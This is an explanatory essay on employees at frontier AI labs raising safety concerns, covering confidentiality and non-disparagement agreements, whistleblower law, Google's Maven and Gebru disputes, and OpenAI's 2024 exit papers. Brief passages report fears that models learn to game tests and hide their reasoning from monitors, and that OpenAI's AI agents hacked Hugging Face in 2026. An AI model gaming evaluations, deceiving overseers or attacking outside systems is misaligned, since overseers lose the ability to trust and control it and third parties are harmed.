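# Staff departures from frontier AI labs and employees' freedom to speak about safety

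## How staff can raise a safety concern, and what can stop them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees often learn of a model's dangers before anyone else. Some have objected in public, resigned over safety, or lost their jobs after speaking up. Contracts and money heavily affect what the public hears of these disputes, because employees sign agreements that limit what they may disclose, and many hold a large part of their wealth in their employer's equity.

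### What only insiders see

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who disclose it voluntarily, to meet an industry standard or because a rule requires it. The information a lab keeps to itself includes details of unreleased models, its own test results, and occasions when someone decided to skip a safeguard.

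Many labs publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks from its models at an acceptable level. But the company may not follow it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe an information gap between the people who carry out such a framework and almost everyone else, including senior management and the board. For example, if a team drops a test in the week before a launch, nobody outside the team may know.

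Unreleased models are even harder to judge from outside, because nobody outside the company can run them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game them. The other is that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning, or write explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That strengthens the case for listening to staff, since only they can observe a model during that period.

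Insiders can also be wrong. Homewood and colleagues count employees with limited visibility among the uninformed. An engineer who sees one alarming test result, for example, may not know what another team has already done about it.

### The routes, from private to public

The least public way to raise a concern is to talk to a manager. This takes little effort and can work the same day, since a manager may be able to rerun a test or delay a launch without embarrassing anyone. But the manager may also be responsible for meeting the deadline, and probably writes the employee's performance review. If the manager does nothing, there may be no record of the concern.

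Reporting a concern through a formal internal channel creates a record of it. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee report a suspected violation under a "Raising Concerns Policy", and the company commits to tracking and investigating reports. Employees may also request a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless gives the framework only 25% for "speak-up culture", because the text guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, for raising a concern. The score covers only the framework's wording, and a company can promise more in a separate policy or fail to do what it promises.

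Directors can overrule a chief executive, which no manager or hotline can do, but they get most of their information from the executives the complaint is about. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, describes one attempt to reach the board, based on accounts from five people familiar with the matter. They said that even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, staff warned OpenAI's top leaders and board about weak security, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The article also cites a person familiar with the company's more recent change of strategy as saying that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the production engineers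 to security infrastructure in August 2026. If so, the change came nearly four years after the first warnings, and may have been prompted more by that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's own AI agents than by the warnings.

A regulator can demand documents and, under some laws, impose penalties. It can also receive trade secrets in confidence, so an employee can give details without leaking them. The European Union's AI Act includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement. But an employee who goes to a regulator gives up control over what happens next and may need a lawyer. For AI, there has also often been no agency with power over the conduct in question.

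Outside evaluators are independent organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, that examine a lab's models or safety practices. They can understand technical complaints that most officials could not. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence from other settings that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they had kept from upper management. But they also list self-censorship among the obstacles, and employees who expect the company to read the reviewer's notes will presumably say less. Employees who talk to evaluators also risk the lab treating the conversation as a leak. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company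 had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and it denied punishing anyone for safety advocacy.

An employee who goes to the press can reach the public and politicians who would never see an internal memo. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collected reactions to Mills's article. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. These responses came quickly, but they were not policy changes. Employees who talk to a reporter usually do so anonymously, which protects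 them but makes their claims harder to test. If the company identifies them, they may face dismissal and a claim for breach of contract.

Staff who resign publicly attach their name to a warning and give up their job to make it. According to KJZZ, the Hugging Face hack contributed to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, and his dire warnings caught the attention of lawmakers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. This is a plausible reason for labs to care about such departures, but Wiblin advocates this kind of pressure and does not measure its effect. Staff can resign only once per employer, and they lose their salary, any equity not yet earned, and access to the information that made the warning worth hearing.

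### Seven restraints

Several different things can stop a former employee from speaking, and one person may be subject to some of them but not others. People often call them all "NDAs", as if they were a single contract.

A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids disclosing a company's non-public information. Labs have good reasons to insist on one. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties in public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The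 Indian Express adds that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. Given these risks, it seems reasonable to forbid staff from deciding for themselves which secrets to share. The evidence for a safety concern is usually secret too, though, so an employee who respects the agreement can say that something is wrong but may be unable to show it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies intellectual property protection as the most important barrier here, because it often hides crucial information.

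A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. A former employee who calls the company reckless without revealing any secret breaches this clause but not a confidentiality agreement. If she instead praises the company's caution and publishes an internal test result to prove her point, she breaches only the confidentiality agreement. The security argument for confidentiality therefore doesn't justify a ban on criticism. A company needs some other reason for that, such as avoiding public quarrels with people it has paid to leave.

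Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had written while still employed there that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprints the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak over his handling of information. The researchers call this a pretext, but even on the company's account, his freedom to criticise it did not protect him against an allegation about secrets.

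A general release is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, commonly in return for severance pay. A former employee who signed only a release can still criticize the company publicly, but she has probably lost the chance to sue over how it treated her. People confuse releases with non-disparagement clauses because one exit document can contain both, in which case anyone who wants the severance pay has to accept both.

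Vested equity is shares or similar units that an employee has already earned by working for the required time. It becomes a restraint when the contract lets the company cancel or withhold it if the employee refuses to sign the exit papers, as OpenAI's agreements did until 2024. For early employees, it can be worth more than everything else they own.

A company can also discourage criticism less openly, through its control of tender offers. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders can sell their equity for cash. If the company decides who may take part, it can leave critics holding shares they cannot sell. A former employee who fears being excluded may keep quiet even if nobody makes a threat. This pressure depends on the company staying private. Anthropic's shares were trading on the stock market by November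 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and shareholders who can sell there do not need a tender offer.

Signing a letter about safety can be much riskier for staff who need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country than for colleagues who don't. In the United States, a specialist on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to sixty days to find a new sponsor, obtain another status or leave.

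Staff may also stay silent to protect their reputations. Few companies do this work, and their researchers know one another, so a manager at a rival may hesitate to hire someone who embarrassed their last employer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI gave a "breach of trust" as its public reason for the October dismissals. An accusation like that can make it harder for a person to get another job, whether or not it is fair. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but an employee deciding whether to speak cannot know in advance whether others will believe them.

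### Dangerous but legal

Employment law may not protect AI staff who raise a safety concern. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and a protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish that person. Bommasani and colleagues explain that existing laws tend to protect a report only if it concerns an eligible topic and the employee follows the prescribed procedure. AI staff have difficulty with the first condition because older protections mostly cover violations of law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a lab that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release breaks a promise and may be dangerous, yet it may not break any law. The company could then be legally free to dismiss an employee who reports it.

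Whistleblower provisions in the United States are also scattered across more than fifty federal statutes, apart from the main act for government employees, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A provision on corporate fraud, for example, is of little use to someone reporting a skipped safety test. Protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but private companies build most of the models.

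Some provisions do cover danger itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses one for government contractors that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This standard can be hard to apply to AI risks. An engineer may think there is a small chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon at some unknown date, while equally qualified colleagues think the chance is negligible. If she is right, the danger is substantial, but it is hardly specific, and she cannot prove it.

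One proposal would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that the disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The test would be whether a sensible person in the employee's position could have thought the danger existed, even if it didn't. This would protect some people who turn out to be mistaken, and companies can fairly object that a mistaken disclosure still reveals real secrets. That objection is much weaker if the law protects only reports to a designated official or body that can keep them confidential, but it would be serious if the law protected disclosure to the press on the same terms. Newer statutes in California and Europe address AI directly, but they only partly fill the gap in legal protection.

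### Exit and voice

An employee who doubts that either contract or law will protect her can leave, or she can stay and try to change the organisation by complaining. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which analysed how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit signals that something is wrong, but voice carries more information because the person complaining can explain the problem.

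Hirschman also argues that the people who care most about quality leave first. When a state school declines, for example, these parents move their children to a private school if they can afford it, and the state school loses the people who could have told it where it had failed. Hirschman (1994), a reprinted extract, extends the point from a firm's customers to an organisation's "most valuable members" and argues that their exit fatally weakens voice. If this applies to labs, each safety researcher who resigns in protest leaves behind a staff slightly less inclined to protest, and management may face less internal pressure after a wave of principled departures than before it.

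It is uncertain how strongly this applies to AI labs. Someone who resigns and publicly explains why is using exit and voice at once. Hirschman allows for something like this in the same extract, where he remarks that the hippies withdrew from society so spectacularly that they came close to voice. A complaint from someone who stays can also carry more weight because they could leave, at least if Wiblin is right that labs fear losing talent. And departures sometimes prompt the people who remain to act. In 1989 the flight of East Germans to the West drove others, who wanted to stay, to protest for change in the streets, and Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article that exit had not undermined voice there.

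## Protests and departures before 2024

In 2018 many Google employees objected to a military contract, and a few resigned. According to Gizmodo (2018), these were the first known mass resignations at Google in protest against a business decision. The company gave in within months, so for some years people who hoped that staff could restrain an AI company could point to this example.

### Project Maven

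Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to classify images from drone footage so that analysts could review it faster. Google signed an eighteen-month contract in September 2017. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal its role by working through a contractor in Virginia. Executives described the deal as worth only $9 million, but Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Many employees first heard of the deal in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company.

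More than 4,000 Google employees, around 5% of the workforce, signed a letter of protest. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to end the project and to adopt and enforce a public policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. Some told Gizmodo that humans should do such potentially lethal work, and others that executives had stopped listening to objections.

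Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review, and that the aim was to save lives. It also said the software was open-source, so the military could have used it without Google's help. A spokesman added that most of the signatures came before the company had a chance to explain itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, defended the contract to staff and hosted debates with speakers on both sides.

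Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene told her division on 1 June 2018 that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" after March 2019. A week later Google published a set of AI principles, and *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) announced that the company would not support AI for weaponised systems. Greene refused to cancel the existing contract, and said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and healthcare. The protesters got a written rule and the end of the contract, but this was less than they had asked for. More than 700 academics had also written to Google, so the staff weren't solely responsible for these changes.

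The Pentagon lost very little, because Palantir, a data analytics company, stepped in shortly afterwards. Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the American military was using the system in every combatant command by March 2026. Google removed its weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Employees who stop their own company from doing something achieve much less if a competitor is willing to do it instead.

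### The walkout and its organisers

The next protest at Google was larger and concerned the company's handling of sexual misconduct. In October 2018, employees learned that the board had approved a $90 million payout to a former executive, Andy Rubin, although it had found a subordinate's claim of sexual misconduct against him credible. More than 20,000 employees and contractors walked out on 1 November, according to the organisers' count reported in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (Segarra, 2018). The protesters' demands included an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that keeps disputes with an employer out of court.

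A week later, Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault but did not address the board seat, according to Fortune's *Google Ends Forced Arbitration After Employee Walkout* (2018). Some organisers kept campaigning, and Google later dropped forced arbitration for all full-time staff. A year after the walkout, most of the other demands were still unmet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019).

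Two of the organisers soon said Google was punishing them. Claire Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout her managers told her she would be demoted and lose half of her reports. By her account, when she complained to human resources, her manager began ignoring her, and someone told her to take medical leave although she wasn't ill. She wrote that the company investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the campaign against Maven, wrote that she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics. Kowitt (2019), in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*, quotes the company's reply: "There has been no retaliation here." Google said it regularly reassigned employees and teams as the business changed.

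Outsiders cannot easily settle a dispute like this, because a genuine reorganisation and a punishment can look the same. But the accusations mattered to colleagues. Roughly 10,000 employees watched a town hall about them, according to an internal posting that Fortune (2019) cited. Both women left the company that summer.

In late 2019 Google dismissed Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, saying that they had broken its data security policies. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to organise, alleged that Google had illegally spied on employees who were organising and then fired these two (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). Google maintained that their conduct was "an unacceptable breach of a trusted responsibility" (KQED, *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on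 Workers Who Tried to Organize*). Berland settled in 2021 on undisclosed terms, with the company still denying wrongdoing (Fortune, 2021), so there was no public finding on whether the security breach was the real reason or a pretext. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagree about a similar question.

Google also made it harder to organise protests like the Maven letter, which had depended on thousands of people being able to find one another. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven. She said the company had learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication, and had shut many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Google, however, said in 2019 that employees had asked for its new rules on internal discussion.

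### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020, the same week the labour board filed its complaint. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, with colleagues and outside academics. It covers the energy the models use, the biases in training data too large for anyone to inspect, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

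Gebru replied that she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. If Google refused, she wrote, she would agree a leaving date with her managers after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and allies, telling them to stop putting effort into diversity work that changed nothing. Google ended her employment immediately. Its management said it was accepting her resignation and that her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

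Gebru and Google agree on most of the events. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, and Google bases its claim that she resigned on this. But her departure was much closer to a dismissal, because she had proposed to negotiate a date and Google instead ended her employment immediately, citing an email she had sent as a reason for not waiting.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research, including ways to make models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks. Colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at such short notice and normally checked for company secrets, not the quality of the literature review.

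Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a protest letter asking Google to explain the decision and commit to academic freedom. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say that Google had been wrong to part with Gebru. In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry, kept the findings private and announced new procedures for sensitive departures. On the same day it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader, who had co-written the paper and had been searching her work account for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper still came out that March, and the dispute had made it far better known.

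### The founding of Anthropic

While Google was arguing with its ethics researchers, a group at OpenAI left without a public quarrel. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Colleagues including his sister Daniela Amodei and several people who had worked on GPT-3, then the company's most capable language model, left with him or soon after. They founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure warmly and said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

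Dario Amodei has since said that the group expected models to keep improving as companies trained them with more computing power, and thought this made it essential to work on safety alongside scale. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. These accounts come from the founders, who have an obvious interest in presenting the split as one of principle. Ambition and personal disagreements may have mattered as well.

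The group founded a competitor, Anthropic, and made no public demands of OpenAI. The founders argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence how others behave. But training such models is expensive and requires investors, who expect products. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By the end of that year, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

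OpenAI lost several of the senior staff who were most worried about safety, as Hirschman would have predicted. Others stayed, and OpenAI set up a large new safety team in 2023. In Hirschman's account, customers and employees mostly leave for existing organisations, but this group founded Anthropic, adding another company to the race they were worried about. Many more safety researchers later moved there, which may or may not have made the labs safer.

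### Geoffrey Hinton's departure

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 without a dispute. He had done much of the early research behind modern neural networks and had worked at the company part-time for a decade. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and ready to retire, so he had less to lose by leaving than most of his colleagues.

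Hinton felt that he couldn't speak as an employee without thinking of his employer, a restraint that no whistleblower law would remove. Nobody has suggested that a contract or a threat had silenced him. But people could sometimes give a warning without resigning. Later that month, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing was safe for them because the statement was about the danger of AI in general. It is much harder for an employee to say that their own company is handling the danger badly.

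### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

The most powerful staff action of these years was in support of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company's board removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, an arrangement meant to let directors put the public good ahead of investors' profits. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

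On 20 November employees published a letter threatening to quit unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. About 95% of the staff signed it (745 of 770, by a later count). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman and now publicly apologised. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had hired Altman and offered jobs at matching pay to anyone who followed him. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats. Altman accepted an internal investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

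The signatories had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale at risk, and some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. A job at Microsoft would have replaced an employee's salary, but probably not the value of their equity in OpenAI, which would have lost nearly all its staff. Altman's return was therefore the best financial outcome for most employees, and the sale went ahead afterwards.

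The employees who signed may have had reasons other than money. The directors had given staff almost no explanation for removing Altman. An internal memo said that the removal was not a response to malfeasance, and Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, denied that it was over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees who trusted Altman had little reason to change their minds. Someone worried about safety could also have reasoned that if everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same models without a non-profit board overseeing them.

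Some employees may have signed the letter out of fear. Toner said in May 2024 that many had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was on the losing side of the dispute, but her claim is plausible because missing names are easy to notice when nearly everyone has signed. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what any one person believed.

OpenAI's staff succeeded because their threat was credible. Almost all of them threatened to leave at once, with another employer waiting and the major investors on their side. The Google employees who quit over Maven left one at a time, and the company could replace them. Safety campaigners would need the same conditions as OpenAI's staff to force a company to delay a profitable model, but a delay would usually lower the value of employees' equity, and investors would be more likely to oppose the campaigners. Staff can overrule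 a board, but they may well use that power against the people whose job is to slow the company down.

### Staff as a check at the end of 2023

Google's retreat over Maven had encouraged the belief that AI companies depended too heavily on scarce engineers to ignore them. The events at OpenAI confirmed this dependence and showed that it could protect a chief executive from his own board. It was still reasonable to think that staff might act as a check on a particular decision, especially one that offended many of them and that they had little to lose by opposing, but there was much less reason to expect this when caution would cost them money.

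Whittaker told Congress in June 2019 that technology workers needed whistleblower protections, because the public could not otherwise learn how companies were using their systems. Congress had passed no such protections for AI staff by the end of 2023.

Outsiders were also judging the labs without knowing that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause. This became public only in May 2024, as several of the company's safety staff were leaving. Until then, few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public, and outsiders could easily have concluded that they had little to complain about.

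## OpenAI's exit agreements and the departures of 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024, and most of them said little about why they left. One likely reason they said so little was the exit agreements that became public in May.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Several of those who left had worked on superalignment, OpenAI's project to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. William Saunders resigned from the superalignment team in February. When a forum user asked him why, he answered "no comment". In July, after OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism, he told a podcast that he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", meaning a company that put new products ahead of safety.

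Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit in April. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He later told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first there" (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

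Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, announced their resignations within hours of each other in mid-May. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman six months earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. In June he co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. He has never said that he left in protest, though many outsiders treated his departure that way.

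Leike's announcement said only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts, which thezvi reprints in full in *OpenAI*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had finally "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to spend far more effort on security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models, and he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling the remaining staff he was counting on them to change the culture. By the end of the month he was working at Anthropic.

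Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, said in May that she had given notice before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She shared their concerns and added some of her own, including how OpenAI made decisions and whether it was accountable for them.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October. He wanted to be more independent, and he said the company's limits on what he could publish had become too tight. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, though he suggested that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this. The company disbanded his team. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance, left the following month and said that the events of the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

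Other departures had no stated connection with safety. Cullen O'Keefe left to run research at a legal institute, and the engineer Evan Morikawa left to join a friend at a robotics company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said in September that she was leaving to have time for her own exploration. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

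Counts of the departures overstate how many people resigned in protest. In May, thezvi listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months, and the company's superalignment team had about twenty members. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven in April over an alleged leak. By the end of May, only two of the seven, Leike and Kokotajlo, had publicly blamed the company's approach to safety.

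Kokotajlo gave a higher figure in August. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months, reducing their number from about thirty to about sixteen. This is one critic's estimate and depends on whose work he counted, but it is consistent with the named departures, which include both leaders of the company's main long-term safety team, who left in the same week.

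### The computing power promised to Leike's team

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Leike wrote in his posts that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do, but he did not mention the 20% figure.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to sources familiar with the team's work, the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised and the company routinely refused its requests. A member of the team told TechCrunch much the same. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported two years later that the team's actual share was around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

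OpenAI had four years to deliver the computing power it had pledged, so providing a small share in the first year was not necessarily a breach. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because 20% of the company's 2023 hardware would be a tiny part of what it expected to own by 2027. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and spread its members across other projects. It did not explain how it would still use the promised computing power on the same problem, which makes it hard to believe that it planned to provide the rest later.

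Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike in a joint statement. They pointed to the work done to release GPT-4 safely and to the company's new safety framework. They also said they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar, and that it would be fine if this delayed releases. They did not address the computing power.

### What the exit papers contained

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a capped share of the company's future profits. Many employees received more in units than in salary. Under the papers they signed on joining, departing employees' vested units would drop to zero unless they signed "a general release of claims" within sixty days. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who uncovered the agreements, found that hardly anyone had given this condition much thought. Even someone who read it carefully would have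 expected an ordinary waiver of legal claims.

Employees had agreed to sign a general release. The document OpenAI gave them under that name when they left included the waiver, but it also contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff, and a requirement to settle disputes by private arbitration.

The non-disparagement clause lasted for life. According to Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, it forbade former employees from criticising the company at all, even on the basis of public information. By her reading, telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor could breach it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that quotes parts of the contract, adds that a signatory who broke the clause became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post also interprets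 a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as forbidding almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this clause was probably meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships.

Former employees also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret, and Piper reported that even admitting it existed was a violation. This made the ban on criticism much more effective, because outsiders did not know to discount a former employee's silence or praise. Recruits also could not learn about the agreement from people who had left.

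Departing employees could have far less time to decide than the sixty days in their joining papers. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts two cases that Vox reviewed in which the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another employee was reminded that failing to sign could affect their equity, and was assured that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

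Even people who signed could lose their units, because the company could also cancel them if it removed someone for "cause". The incorporation documents of the entity that handled employees' equity went further, giving the company "sole and absolute discretion" to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

The same documents let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers, the only times holders could sell their equity. After one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that he could lose his units and instead told him that he would be shut out of future sales. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, wrote that the company had not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague, so she had to wait for a tender offer.

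### What refusing could cost

Suppose an employee leaves with vested units worth $1 million at the price of the last tender offer. Her position depends on whether she signs the exit agreement and on which powers OpenAI uses.

| Her choice | Units she keeps | Cash she can expect | Freedom to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs | $1 million | Up to $1 million at the next tender offer, if OpenAI admits her | None, for life |
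| She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | None | None | Full, apart from confidential information |
| She refuses and OpenAI bars her from sales | $1 million on paper | None until the company lists its shares, someone buys it, or it relents | Full, apart from confidential information |

If OpenAI cancels the units, she loses the whole million. Even if she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of that, refusing costs her $200,000 on average, and she risks losing most of what she owns.

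Barring a former employee from selling her vested units can cost her nearly as much as cancelling them. If she holds units valued at $1 million, expects OpenAI to list its shares in five years at the same value, and discounts future money at 10% a year, the units are worth about $621,000 to her today. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance of a listing, they are worth about $310,000, a loss of more than two-thirds. OpenAI can still truthfully say that it has never taken away anyone's vested equity.

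Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, and estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million, which implies that the family would have had about $300,000 left. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in the future, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

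Kokotajlo was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining continued to apply. By giving up the money, he kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI and to tell people about the exit papers. The second right turned out to matter more, because people who had signed the papers could not safely describe what they had agreed to, and a person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. In June, he and Saunders were among those who signed an open letter demanding a right to warn.

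### From Vox's first report to the memo of 23 May

Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper this would be a policy change. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

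Altman apologised the next day. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the episode. He claimed he hadn't known about the practice, and accepted that he should have. He said the team had already been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and he invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him, which left them to come forward individually to the head of the company they were afraid of.

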